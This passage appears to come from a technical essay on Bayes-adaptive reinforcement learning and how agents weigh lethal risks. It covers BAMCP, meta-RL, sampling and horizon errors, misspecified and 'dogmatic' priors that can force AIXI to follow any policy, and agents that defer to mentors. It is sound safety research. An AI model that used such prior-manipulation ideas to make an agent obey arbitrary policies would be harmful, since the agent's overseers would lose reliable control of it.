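Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2012, builds a tree of possible futures. The root is the agent's present situation, and each branch is a history, meaning a sequence of actions and results. For every action at every point in the tree, the algorithm stores the number of simulated tries and the average return that followed. Before each real action, it repeats four steps until its time runs out:

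1. Draw one possible world from the agent's current beliefs.
2. Simulate a life in that world from the root, using the averages in the tree to choose actions.
3. On reaching a history that isn't in the tree yet, add it, and estimate the remaining return by following a simple default policy.
4. Update the average of every action taken along the way.

In the second step, the simulated agent takes the action a with the highest value of

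$$Q(h,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}}$$

Q is the average return for that action after history h, N(h) is the number of simulations that have passed through h, N(h,a) is the number that then took action a, and c is a constant. The second term is an optimism bonus that applies only inside the simulation, where a death uses up only computing time. The agent chooses its real action by comparing the averages without the bonus.

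In the lethal room with p = 0.07, about 7% of simulated visits end in death, 20% find a rich room and 73% find an empty one. The simulated agent chooses before it learns which world the algorithm drew, so the average for entering includes all three outcomes. After the first step, simulations that find a rich room follow one branch, where staying is best, and those that find an empty room follow another, where leaving is best. With enough simulations, the averages approach 19.87 for entering and 20 for staying out, so the agent stays out.

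Unlike posterior sampling, BAMCP averages over many sampled worlds before the agent does anything.

Because simulations with different outcomes follow different branches, BAMCP needs Bayes' rule only at the root. Earlier tree planners updated the belief at every simulated step. Updating only at the root makes complicated priors practical. Guez and colleagues ran BAMCP on an infinite grid where each row and column has its own hidden richness, so a find in one square is evidence about others. A similar prior could represent burrows that share a snake. BAMCP also generates only the parts of a world that a simulation visits, which made it 35 times faster in one maze.

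### What BAMCP guarantees, and how it scored

Guez and colleagues prove that, with a suitable c, BAMCP's estimate of the value at the root converges to within ε/(1 − γ) of the Bayes-optimal value as the number of simulations grows. Each simulation stops once even the largest possible reward, after discounting, is smaller than ε. With unlimited computing time and a small ε, BAMCP is therefore as cautious as the exact policy.

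There is no such bound for a limited number of simulations. Guez and colleagues note that the search can go wrong for a long time if the best plan lies in a part of the tree where most plans do badly. A narrow safe path across dangerous ground would be an example.

BAMCP was tested on four standard problems: a loop of nine states, two grids with one rewarding square each, and a maze of 264 states with three flags to collect. The planner had between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds per step. The table gives the total reward over 1,000 steps in the loop and the small grid, 2,000 in the large grid and 20,000 in the maze.

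| Method | Loop | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965 |
| BFS3, another tree search | 382.2 | 66.0 | 10.4 | 241 |
| SBOSS, a variant of BOSS | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671 |
| Kolter and Ng's bonus | 386.0 | 67.5 | 10.0 | 185 |

BAMCP scored very slightly higher than the other algorithms in the loop and much higher in the maze, where the best earlier result was 818, from a method based on the value of information. Guez and colleagues tuned the other three algorithms separately for each problem but kept BAMCP's c at 3 for all of them. More planning time improved BAMCP's results but worsened those of SBOSS, because merging more sampled worlds made SBOSS more optimistic.

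The paper describes no lethal states in any of these problems. The scores are good evidence that BAMCP explores efficiently, but they don't test its caution.

### Mushrooms that cost 15 but don't kill

The mushroom experiments, which used the tree-search planner BAMCP, come closer to a test of caution. Guez and colleagues gave the planner a prior in which mushrooms come in an unknown number of kinds, each with its own typical colours, smells and chance of being poisonous. A new mushroom probably belongs to a kind that has already turned up often, but it may be the first of a new kind. With one common setting of this prior, the tenth mushroom has a one-in-ten chance of being the first of a new kind.

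Although the real mushrooms did not come from this model, the prior was useful because it let the agent apply the result of one meal to similar-looking mushrooms and ignore those that looked unlike anything it had eaten.

Among the competing methods, posterior sampling did worse when it kept each sampled world for about 33 steps than when it drew a new one every step, because it reacted more slowly to bad meals. It also did worse with logistic regression, a simpler model that applies one set of feature weights to every mushroom. An optimistic method using that simpler model explored too much. The results are averages over 50 runs of 150 steps each, with a discount factor of 0.97. Guez and colleagues plot the returns without printing the numbers, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps.

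The agent permanently loses 15 on a poisonous mushroom, but the task has no lethal state. The next mushroom arrives as usual, and the agent can use what it learned from the bad one.

The difference affects how sure the agent has to be before eating. An agent that could recognise every poisonous mushroom would earn about 57 in discounted reward over an endless sequence. Suppose it meets one doubtful mushroom that would teach it nothing about others. Eating takes an extra step, so with a penalty of 15 for eating poison, the agent should eat only if it is at least 83% sure the mushroom is edible. If poison ended all future reward instead, it would need to be about 94% sure.

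BAMCP's caution also depended on how heavily it weighted future rewards. In the artificial version of the task, raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.96 made the planner skip fewer problems. A higher discount factor had the same effect in the lethal room. These tests used 60,000 simulations per step, so they show how the planner behaves with extensive search.

### Policies learned from many training worlds

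A program can also do its planning in advance. Meta-reinforcement learning trains the program in one world after another, adjusting it to earn more reward while it is still identifying which world it is in.

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) has two main parts, a network and a policy. The network summarises the history of states, actions and rewards as an approximate belief about the current world. It learns to do this by predicting past and future states and rewards. The policy chooses actions from the current state and that belief. After training, the agent needs no search because the policy has already learned how to act under each belief.

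Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD on a small grid with a hidden goal. Each agent had six episodes of 15 steps and returned to the start after each one. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible goal squares systematically and, from the second episode on, does as well as an agent that knows where the goal is. VariBAD reached that level by the third episode, and posterior sampling needed all six.

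The training worlds serve as the prior. If 7% of them contain a lethal room and death ends the reward, the policy with the highest average return stays out. If none of them does, the best policy goes in, even if the agent later meets many lethal rooms. Beck and colleagues note that flexible programs of this type often adapt quickly within their training distribution but generalise poorly outside it.

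Including lethal worlds in training isn't enough to produce caution if death is only temporary. In the standard set-up that Beck and colleagues describe, an agent that reaches a terminal state starts a new episode in the same world, and it moves to a new world only after several episodes.

The lethal room shows this effect when there is no discounting and each episode lasts 20 steps. With one episode, entering and staying each have the same value as before, so the threshold for p is again 0.063. With two episodes in the same world, the agent can discover a rich room in the first and use it throughout the second. That information adds 2 to the expected return, so entering at once is worthwhile at p = 0.07.

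When p is above 0.1, the agent should wait until the last step of the first episode, when dying loses it only one step of reward, and go in then. This raises its expected return by 1.3 at any p. Exploring this way is sensible with a spare life, but a policy trained like this would take the same risk when it had only one life. Beck and colleagues describe a training method that goes further by setting all rewards in the practice episodes to zero, so dying early in practice doesn't reduce the return used in training.

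### Recent experiments

A direct test would be to train agents on worlds where death ends all reward, vary the share of lethal worlds, and check whether the agents avoid unfamiliar places more as that share rises. There seems to be no published experiment of exactly this kind from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist under a different name.

The closest work is probably *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026). Li and colleagues train a simulated running robot that doesn't know which direction or speed will earn reward, under a speed limit that often conflicts with the reward. PEARL, a method based on posterior sampling, earned high returns but severely violated the limit. Their own method kept violations near zero and still earned competitive returns.

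PEARL's violations are not evidence against Bayes-optimal caution. PEARL could still collect reward after breaking the limit, so maximizing reward did not require avoiding violations. The new method avoids them because it adds a danger term in the form of a constraint. A separate program estimates the risk of each action and overrides those that are too risky.

The risk estimate used by Li and colleagues is more relevant. It is a safety value that gives a fixed credit for each step before the first violation and nothing afterwards. Maximising that value over the robot's beliefs is a BAMDP in which every violation is lethal and survival is the only reward. Their results therefore suggest that training can produce caution from a reward that stops at the first violation. But they report results only for the combined system, and a reward for survival alone doesn't test whether an agent weighs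 danger against gain correctly.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents only to maximise reward. The agents learned to seek information when they could remember earlier steps and their training worlds shared a structure. This is evidence that exploration needs no bonus, but it is little evidence on whether agents would hold back from danger.

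In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on tasks where it had up to three attempts from the same starting point. In MineSweeper, it succeeded on the first attempt 44.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the best ordinary training method, but within three attempts it succeeded 74.4% of the time, compared with 55.1%. An online shopping task showed the same pattern, but in the puzzle game Sokoban the first attempts were about equally successful. Weaker first attempts would be expected if retries make early failure matter less, although the experiment doesn't separate risk-taking from other explanations.

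In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the Bayes-adaptive approach to mathematical reasoning. They train language models to treat several candidate answers as hypotheses and to change strategy when the results count against one. The trained models used up to half as many tokens, or pieces of text, as models trained with a standard method. A mistaken step in this setting is reversible, since the model can try again using some extra tokens.

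The paper's theoretical example depends on being able to try again after a wrong answer. The correct answer is equally likely to be any of four options. A policy that can go back always finds it, while a fixed policy succeeds a quarter of the time. If the first wrong answer ended the attempt, both would succeed a quarter of the time.

### Too few sampled worlds

Even with the right prior, a planner that samples possible worlds can miss a danger because none of its samples contain it. With p at 0.07 and 30 sampled worlds, the chance of drawing no lethal world is 0.93³⁰, or about 11%. In almost all of those cases, the planner chooses to enter the room.

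Plans can also go wrong because the sample contains too few lethal worlds or too many rich ones. If the planner draws 30 worlds and values each one exactly, it plans to enter about 47% of the time, although the Bayes-optimal agent stays out. A planner that draws a new sample at every step would enter within five steps about 96% of the time.

Each of these mistakes lowers the expected return by only 0.13, because at p = 0.07 the room is close to the threshold, but the agent still takes a 7% risk of death that it should have declined. The planner would need about 7,800 draws to make the right decision 95% of the time. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one lethal world, it needs 42 draws if p = 0.07, but about 3,000 if p = 0.001.

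BAMCP partly corrects this error because it simulates the actions that look best more often. If a room looks safe by luck, the simulated agent keeps visiting it, and the average falls as some of those visits are fatal. The opposite error can last longer. If a room is worth the risk but the first few simulated visits are fatal, BAMCP tries it less often in simulation, so the low average takes longer to correct.

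Oversampling bad worlds is a more direct way to keep dangers from being missed in the sample. The planner could draw 15 lethal worlds and 15 others, average each group separately, and weight the averages by 7% and 93%. Every plan would then include the danger at its correct probability. But this requires identifying lethal worlds before simulating them, and it leaves only 15 draws for estimating the possible gain. In the room example, the planner would still choose to enter about 41% of the time. If it left out the weights, it would act as though half of all such rooms were lethal.

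A learned policy has the same problem during training. Li and colleagues used 100 training worlds in one experiment. If one world in a thousand were lethal, 100 sampled worlds would include no lethal ones about 90% of the time, and training on them would not teach the policy to avoid the danger.

### Searches that stop too soon

A planner can also miss harm that lies beyond its planning horizon. Suppose a room gives a reward of 1.5 per step, but the door locks behind the agent and a gas leak kills it after 20 steps. Entering is worth about 19.2, less than the 20 from staying in the familiar place. A planner that looks only ten steps ahead values entering at 12.0 and staying at 8.0, so the agent enters.

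A 20-step search reaches the death but still values entering at 19.2 and staying at only 12.8, because it leaves out the reward that a living agent would collect after those 20 steps. Staying gets the higher value only when the search reaches 64 steps.

BAMCP gives no value to anything beyond its cut-off, so its ε has to be small. In the lethal room, an ε of 0.1 stops each simulation after 53 steps, but the guarantee allows an error of 2, which is more than the 1.2 that a harmless visit would gain. To reduce the allowed error to 0.1, each simulation must run for 112 steps, which takes about twice as long, and the tree has many more histories to cover.

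The simple policy that BAMCP follows beyond its search tree can cause the opposite mistake, overestimating danger. In the benchmark tests, this policy chose a random action half the time. On a cliff path where one action in four leads over the edge, its random actions would give it a 12.5% chance of falling at each step, so a usable path would look deadly until the tree extended along it.

### Value estimates that spread to lethal states

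A planner can use a learned estimate of each state's value instead of searching further. The estimate must generalise from states in the training data to similar ones, so it may overvalue a lethal state that looks very like a safe one.

Suppose an agent is near a cliff. The positions one, two, three and four steps from the edge are each worth 20, and the position just over the edge is worth 0. A program estimates value as a straight-line function of distance, using data in which falls appear a tenth as often as each safe position. The best-fitting line gives the fall a value of 17.4. If each safe move earned a reward of 1, an agent next to the edge would step over it for a berry worth 3, because it would estimate the value of that step at 19.5 and of its best safe move at 19.2.

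If the data contained as many falls as visits to each safe position, the line would give the fall a value of 8 and the agent would stay on the cliff. But the estimate for the ground next to the edge would drop to 12, making the agent too reluctant to walk there. A neural network can fit a sharper boundary than a straight line, but it needs examples on both sides to learn where the boundary is.

When a training procedure can detect death, it can set the future value to exactly zero instead of estimating it. Li and colleagues do this for violations, and they also train two networks and use the lower of their estimates. Setting the value to zero works only for deaths that occur in training. Using the lower estimate reduces the agent's value estimates wherever the networks differ, including in safe places. Subtracting a penalty near known dangers would take less computation, but it would add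 a separate danger term.

A learned belief can omit information about a danger that the policy needs. VariBAD's belief network is trained mainly to predict states and rewards. A trap that appears in one world in a hundred adds little to the average prediction error, so the network could fail to encode signs of the trap and still predict well, even if those signs matter more to the agent's return than anything else in the history. Training the belief network to increase return as well might preserve them. Zintgraf and colleagues found this usually unnecessary in their tasks, and leaving it out made training considerably faster and kept the two objectives from interfering with each other.

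## What happens when the prior is wrong

Even with unlimited computing time, an exact planner is only as cautious as its prior makes it. In the lethal room, entering is worth 21.2 − 19p and staying out is worth 20. Suppose an agent believes that p is 0.01 when it is really 0.2. It enters, expecting 21.0, but gets 17.4 on average, and it can't correct its belief because the experience that would do so is fatal.

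An agent with the opposite error believes that p is 0.2 when the room is harmless. It stays out permanently and forgoes 1.2. Nothing it sees in the familiar place is evidence about the room, so its belief never changes. Timid mice that keep away from a new object may be in the same position.

An error costs nothing unless it puts the agent on the wrong side of the threshold of 0.063:

| Believed p | True p | Choice | Expects | Gets on average | Loss from the error |
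|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | enters | 21.0 | 20.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | enters | 21.0 | 17.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | stays out | 20 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0 | stays out | 20 | 20 | 1.2 |

In this room, an agent that is too cautious loses at most 1.2, while one that is too bold can lose 14 if every room that isn't rich is lethal. The imbalance depends on the rewards, and a larger possible reward would increase the loss from excessive caution.

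Evidence seen from a distance can keep an agent with a mistaken prior out of a lethal room, but only if the prior is close enough to the truth. Suppose, as before, that a shed snakeskin lies outside half of the lethal rooms and 5% of the others. An agent that starts with an estimate of 0.01 and happens to notice a skin raises its estimate to about 0.09 and stays out. If p is 0.2, noticing such signs without having to search for them raises this agent's average return from 17.4 to about 19.3. An agent that starts at 0.001 raises its estimate only to about 0.01 and still enters.

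### The dogmatic prior

Even a prior that rules nothing out may not protect against such errors. AIXI's prior gives some weight to every computable environment, usually more if a shorter program can describe it. The weighted sum of these environments is a universal mixture, written ξ, and AIXI maximises expected discounted reward in that mixture.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the weights do too. This hardly matters for pure prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that switching languages changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions about a deterministic sequence only by a constant. They prove that this guarantee does not extend to an agent that acts.

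Their main theorem applies to any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any small positive number ε, with values scaled so that 1 means maximal reward forever. For any such choice, there is another universal mixture, ξ′, under which the next action of π is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed π so far and following it further is worth more than ε under ξ.

The proof constructs an imaginary world, ν. This world behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent does what π prescribes. From the first action that π would not have taken, it gives zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

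$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

It still gives every computable environment some weight, because ξ does. (The weights of a universal prior may add up to less than 1.)

While the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so no observation can shift belief from one to the other. The agent's belief in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) and its belief in ξ at ε/(1 + ε). With ε at 0.1, these are 91% and 9%, even after a million steps.

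At any point, continuing to obey has the same value in both ν and ξ, and by assumption that value is more than ε. Disobeying is worth nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its overall value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore obeys. Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic because it can make AIXI conform to any ideology, as long as the expected future reward from following it isn't very low.

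The agent reasons correctly. It does the same calculation as at the door of the lethal room, but it believes that there is a lethal room behind every door. The more comfortable its life already is, the easier the dogma is to sustain. Suppose obeying is worth V, on a scale where the best possible outcome is worth 1, and disobeying is fatal with probability q. Disobeying is then worth at most 1 − q, so the agent will obey if q is above 1 − V. The familiar place gives a reward of 1 when the highest possible reward is 1.5, so staying is worth 2/3, and a probability of just over 1/3 that leaving is fatal would keep the agent there whatever else it believed.

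The policy π can be reckless. If π enters every burrow, then ν is a world in which staying outside is fatal, and AIXI enters burrow after burrow until one kills it. A prior that includes lethal states makes an agent cautious about those states, but they may not be the states that are actually lethal.

Leike and Hutter also conclude that, for any computable policy, some universal prior brings AIXI's expected return at the start as close as one likes to that policy's return in every environment. The proof only has to fix the agent's behaviour until discounting makes later rewards negligible. With a discount factor of 0.95, fixing the first 90 steps is enough to keep the difference between the two returns within 1% of the maximum possible return. They also show that if the agent has a finite lifetime, any policy at all is uniquely optimal under some universal prior.

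They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a finite lifetime. The prior's language scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before they take effect, so every sequence of actions has the same expected result. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid or approach a cliff edge, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

These results show that it is not enough for the prior to include the true world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that also predict their own actions. It relies on the standard result that Bayesian predictions converge to the truth if the true world is among the hypotheses, a condition known as a grain of truth. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior meets that condition in any computable world. But as Leike and Hutter point out, AIXI learns the value of the actions it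 takes, but generally not of other actions.

A reasonable prior may not be dogmatic by accident, since the construction gives most of its weight to one contrived world. If the rule "any deviation leads to hell" takes 20 extra bits to describe, a prior based on program length gives a world with that rule about a millionth of the weight of the same world without it. A threat that improbable hardly lowers the value of deviating. However, the number of extra bits depends on the description language, and Leike and Hutter see no agreed natural choice in sight. A prior that dismisses every complicated threat can also dismiss real ones, such as a snake in a burrow, which is also an extra rule about the world.

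### When it is right to stop exploring

Leike and Hutter suggest that extra exploration could fix a bad prior. A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't explore forever on its own. In the earlier example from Cohen and colleagues, the agent has a safe action worth 0.5 and an uncertain one. It tries the uncertain action at first but gives it up after a late failure, and both choices follow from its prior.

The prior gives probability 1/2 to the uncertain action never giving a reward, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to it giving a reward of 1 on every step from step i onward. The probability that it gives this reward from the start (i = 0) is therefore 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9.

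An agent that tries the uncertain action immediately has a 1/4 chance of a lifetime value of 1. Otherwise, it loses a step and returns to the safe action, which is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value of trying is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875.

If the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it has ruled out every start up to that step. The probability that the action will never pay rises to 102/103. Even if the action were certain to pay immediately in the remaining case, another try would be worth at most

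$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times1\approx0.455.$$

The agent is right never to try again. By the same calculation, a failure at step 8 or later ends its exploration. If each failed try also carried a 5% chance of death, a failure at step 5 would end it.

But if the uncertain action does start yielding reward at step 1,000, the agent will get half the reward it could for the rest of its life. It doesn't keep checking for this change because checking forever would lose more reward on average than it gained. Guaranteeing that the agent will eventually act well in every world requires a stronger criterion than Bayes-optimality.

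### Why guaranteed learning is fatal

The stronger standard is asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent to eventually act as well as it can from its current situation, in every computable environment. The strong form requires the gap between the value of its policy and the best value available to tend to zero with probability 1. The weak form requires this only of the gap's average over time. Orseau proved that AIXI meets neither in general, because it can stop exploring, like the agent that stops trying the uncertain action.

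Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent satisfying the strong form is certain to end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", their term for being unable to reach any state in which it could be destroyed. They remark that staff at mental hospitals know even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction, so a real-world agent that cannot possibly destroy itself has probably lost most of its abilities.

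The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption. The environment may still give the maximal reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't do so nearly all the time.

The central step is a lemma that the agent must "try everything". If a recognisable situation recurs forever, the agent will carry out each computable plan from that situation, for any given length of time, infinitely many times.

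To see why, suppose the agent gives up some plan after carrying it out nine times. A second world could be identical to the real one until the agent carries out the plan a tenth time, and then give maximal reward forever. This second world is computable, so the agent has to do well in it too. But the agent never makes the tenth attempt, so it sees and does the same things in both worlds. In the second world, it keeps passing up a value of 1 for one that, by the No Heaven assumption, stays below 1. That contradicts asymptotic optimality, so the agent can't have given up the plan.

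Suppose a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, and the opportunity keeps recurring. The agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and because it never stops trying, its chance of surviving forever is zero.

This proof and the proof about the dogmatic prior both use an imaginary world that matches the real one until the agent tries a new action, so no earlier observation can rule that world out. In one proof, the new action leads to hell, and an agent that believes this never explores. In the other, it leads to heaven, and an agent that can't risk missing it never stops exploring.

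The theorem doesn't apply to Bayes-optimal agents, which may stop exploring, or to agents that need to do well only in a restricted class of worlds, such as a class without imaginary heavens. It also doesn't specify when the destruction happens, which could be long after any period the agent's designers care about. For a program that only plays chess and could never destroy itself, being "incapacitated" is no real loss.

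The weak standard leads to a slightly weaker conclusion, because opportunities for destruction may continue if they become rare enough. But Cohen and colleagues say their results cover all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, even without the No Heaven assumption. One of these agents uses posterior sampling, and the other two explore according to how much information they expect to gain.

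An agent with no outside help therefore faces a dilemma. If it is certain to learn eventually which actions are best, it will also try the fatal ones. If it weighs each risk correctly by its prior, it may never learn that the prior was wrong. One member of Cohen's team wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal.

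### Traps and learnable priors

The usual measure of learning is regret, the difference between the agent's expected return and that of an agent that knows the true world. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) treats a world as learned if the regret per step tends to zero as the agent plans further ahead. Once the agent enters a trap, its regret per step can no longer tend to zero, because it keeps losing reward at a constant rate.

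Kosoy's example is a bounded version of the Heaven or Hell problem described earlier. One action gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent keeps choosing it, while choosing the other even once leads to zero reward forever. The agent can't tell in advance which is which. If each action is equally likely to be the safe one, the agent loses on average half the reward it could have received, and giving more weight to future rewards doesn't reduce that fraction.

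The lethal room is also unlearnable in this sense. An agent that knew what was inside would enter only a rich room and would average 1.1 per step over a very long life. An agent that doesn't know averages 1.1 − p if it enters and 1 if it stays out, so its regret per step is at least the smaller of p and 0.1. A Bayes-optimal agent achieves that minimum, which is zero only if p is zero.

This kind of regret measures ignorance and doesn't imply that the agent chose badly. Suppose the room became rich, empty or lethal at random when an agent first entered it, with the same probabilities as before. No agent could know the result in advance, so the Bayes-optimal agent would have no regret, although it would make the same choice and die just as often.

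The usual ways around the problem are to assume that there are no traps, or not to count a trap against the agent once it is in one. Kosoy objects that neither is acceptable for a spacecraft or for surgery, where no simulation captures all the details. The remaining option is to give the agent outside knowledge. Much of that knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down as a prior, so Kosoy proposes letting the agent hand over individual decisions to an adviser.

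### Handing decisions to an adviser

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, all equally likely. Each describes how the world might work and how the adviser would behave in it. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It draws one hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a fixed period, as in posterior sampling.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If the adviser would never take that action under one of them, the agent delegates the decision.
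3. It watches what the adviser does and what happens, and updates its beliefs.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a cut-off.

The adviser must be "sane" under every hypothesis, meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and has at least some small probability of taking an optimal action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* describes an earlier version that needed an adviser whose most likely action was always the optimal one.

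Posterior sampling alone would send the agent into the room as soon as it sampled a world where the room was rich. Kosoy's agent delegates instead, because the room might be lethal and the adviser would not enter a lethal room. Suppose the adviser enters a rich room one time in ten and never enters any other kind. If the adviser goes in, the agent knows that the room is rich. After 20 refusals, the probability that the room is rich falls from 20% to about 3%. An agent that could keep asking without losing reward would average about 21.4 for any value of p, because the adviser removes the entire 19p that danger would otherwise subtract.

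Kosoy proves that a sufficiently patient agent has small regret and rarely delegates. Making the agent's planning horizon 16 times longer halves the bound on regret per step and only doubles the bound on the number of delegations. Doubling the number of hypotheses roughly triples the regret bound.

The protection is limited because the agent discards hypotheses whose probability is below a cut-off. If it discards the true hypothesis, it may treat a lethal action as safe. In Kosoy's construction, the cut-off shrinks only as the fourth root of 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. Ignoring constants, it falls to 1% when the agent plans about 100 million steps ahead. The guarantee therefore applies to very patient agents and offers little assurance about rare dangers on shorter timescales.

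A sane adviser also has to understand the dangers it faces already. If a burrow is slowly filling with gas, for example, waiting is an action that destroys long-term value, so the adviser has to know to leave in time.

### The agent with a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose their own solution, an agent called Mentee. It has a prior over all computable environments and another over the policies its mentor might be following. On each step, it estimates how much it would learn about both by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

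The probability that Mentee defers to its mentor provably tends to zero, and the value of its policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's. The probability falls because the prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty. If Mentee kept expecting to learn a substantial amount, it would keep deferring and gain infinite information, which is impossible.

This guarantee is weaker than Kosoy's, which is to approach the best possible reward, but it covers every computable environment rather than a short list of finite ones. The mentor can be far from optimal, but its policy must be among those that Mentee considers possible, and users must trust the mentor not to cause the disaster they fear. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee can still destroy itself while acting on its own if it generalises poorly from what it has seen.

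They tested an approximate version on a grid of 100 cells. Some cells held a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 three times out of four, and each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

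The experiment supports the claim that even a poor mentor can make exploration safer. It didn't include an agent that maximises expected reward with no added exploration, which would have been a more direct test of Bayes-optimal caution. Such an agent might not have moved at all. Its prior would have given each unknown cell a 25% chance of being a trap. With the test's discount factor of 0.99, a trap is worth −3,000 and a dispenser at most 75, so stepping into an unknown cell would have lost about 700 on average. If the agent stayed put, it would have been safe but earned nothing, so a mentor could still have helped it a great deal.

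### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's agent and Mentee both rely on a prior, but the agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) does not. It knows nothing about the environment at the start, never observes its rewards and may never see the same situation twice. At any step, it can ask a mentor what the mentor would do.

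The agent assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. More exactly, using the mentor's action from situation s′ in situation s changes the chance of disaster by at most a constant L times the distance between s and s′. Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-ray images, where spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer.

On each step, the agent predicts what the mentor would do. It then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is similar enough, the agent takes the predicted action; otherwise it asks for help. It also asks at random now and then to improve its predictions. For longer tasks, it requires a closer match, because small risks have more time to add up.

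*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) distinguishes the average chance of catastrophe per step from the total chance over the whole task. The stricter standard is needed because the first can be low while the second is high. An agent with a 1% chance of disaster on each step has almost no chance of surviving 10,000 steps. The total chance has to tend to zero as the task gets longer, and the paper gives an algorithm that achieves this.

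Plaut and colleagues prove that a method of this kind also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, while the share of steps on which it asks for help tends to zero. They measure regret against the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so if the agent falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided, the loss counts as regret even if the agent then acts as well as it can.

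Both the regret and the number of questions grow at most in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions in one dimension and about 530,000 in ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of similarity, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation.

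The mentor may be suboptimal here too, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor. If the mentor walks into lethal rooms, the agent can follow without incurring any regret relative to the mentor. Kosoy's agent can outperform a suboptimal adviser because that adviser never acts unsafely and sometimes shows the best action.

In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), the helper instead rescues the agent from states it can't get out of by itself, such as one where a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. The agent learns to recognise and avoid these states, and calls for help if it ends up in one anyway. In simulated control tasks, it needed fewer interventions than existing methods. The helper doesn't have to know in advance what is dangerous, but it has to be able to undo the damage, so the method offers no protection against death.

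### Whether a mistaken agent would ask

A Bayes-optimal agent needs no special rule for asking for advice. If an adviser is available, asking is one more action in the BAMDP, and the agent asks when it expects the answer's benefit to exceed the reward it loses by asking. But it estimates that benefit from its prior, so an agent with a wrong prior can misjudge when to ask.

Suppose an adviser knows whether the room is lethal, and asking takes one step without food. An agent that correctly believes p is 0.2 values asking at about 20.3 and staying away at 20, so it asks. An agent that wrongly believes p is 0.01 values asking at about 20.1 and entering at 21.0, so it enters without asking. It averages 17.4, when asking would have averaged about 20.3.

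The rule used by Plaut and colleagues would make both agents ask, because neither has seen anything like the room before. Kosoy's rule would too, if the lethal hypothesis had survived the cut-off. Both rules are danger terms. The first makes an agent ask whenever a situation is too unlike those it has seen, and the second forbids any action that is unsafe under at least one remaining hypothesis. They protect an agent whose prior understates the danger, but they also make a well-informed agent ask unnecessary questions.

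When there is no one to ask, an agent can still learn from harm that it survives. Plaut and colleagues mention that someone who has had serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards, an effect their model doesn't capture. Cohen and colleagues similarly point out that parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child could break an arm but not a neck, which gives the child's beliefs time to become accurate before the stakes rise. For a Bayesian agent, this works only if the prior connects survivable harm to fatal harm. An agent that thinks minor and fatal injuries have unrelated causes can suffer many minor ones without becoming more careful about fatal ones.

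## Whether a prior can do the work of a fear term

If an agent enters lethal rooms because its prior understates the danger, its designer can correct the prior or add a fear term. A fear term is a danger term that subtracts reward when the agent dies or gets close to something dangerous. An observer often couldn't tell from the agent's behaviour which change the designer had made.

### Why the two are interchangeable in a single choice

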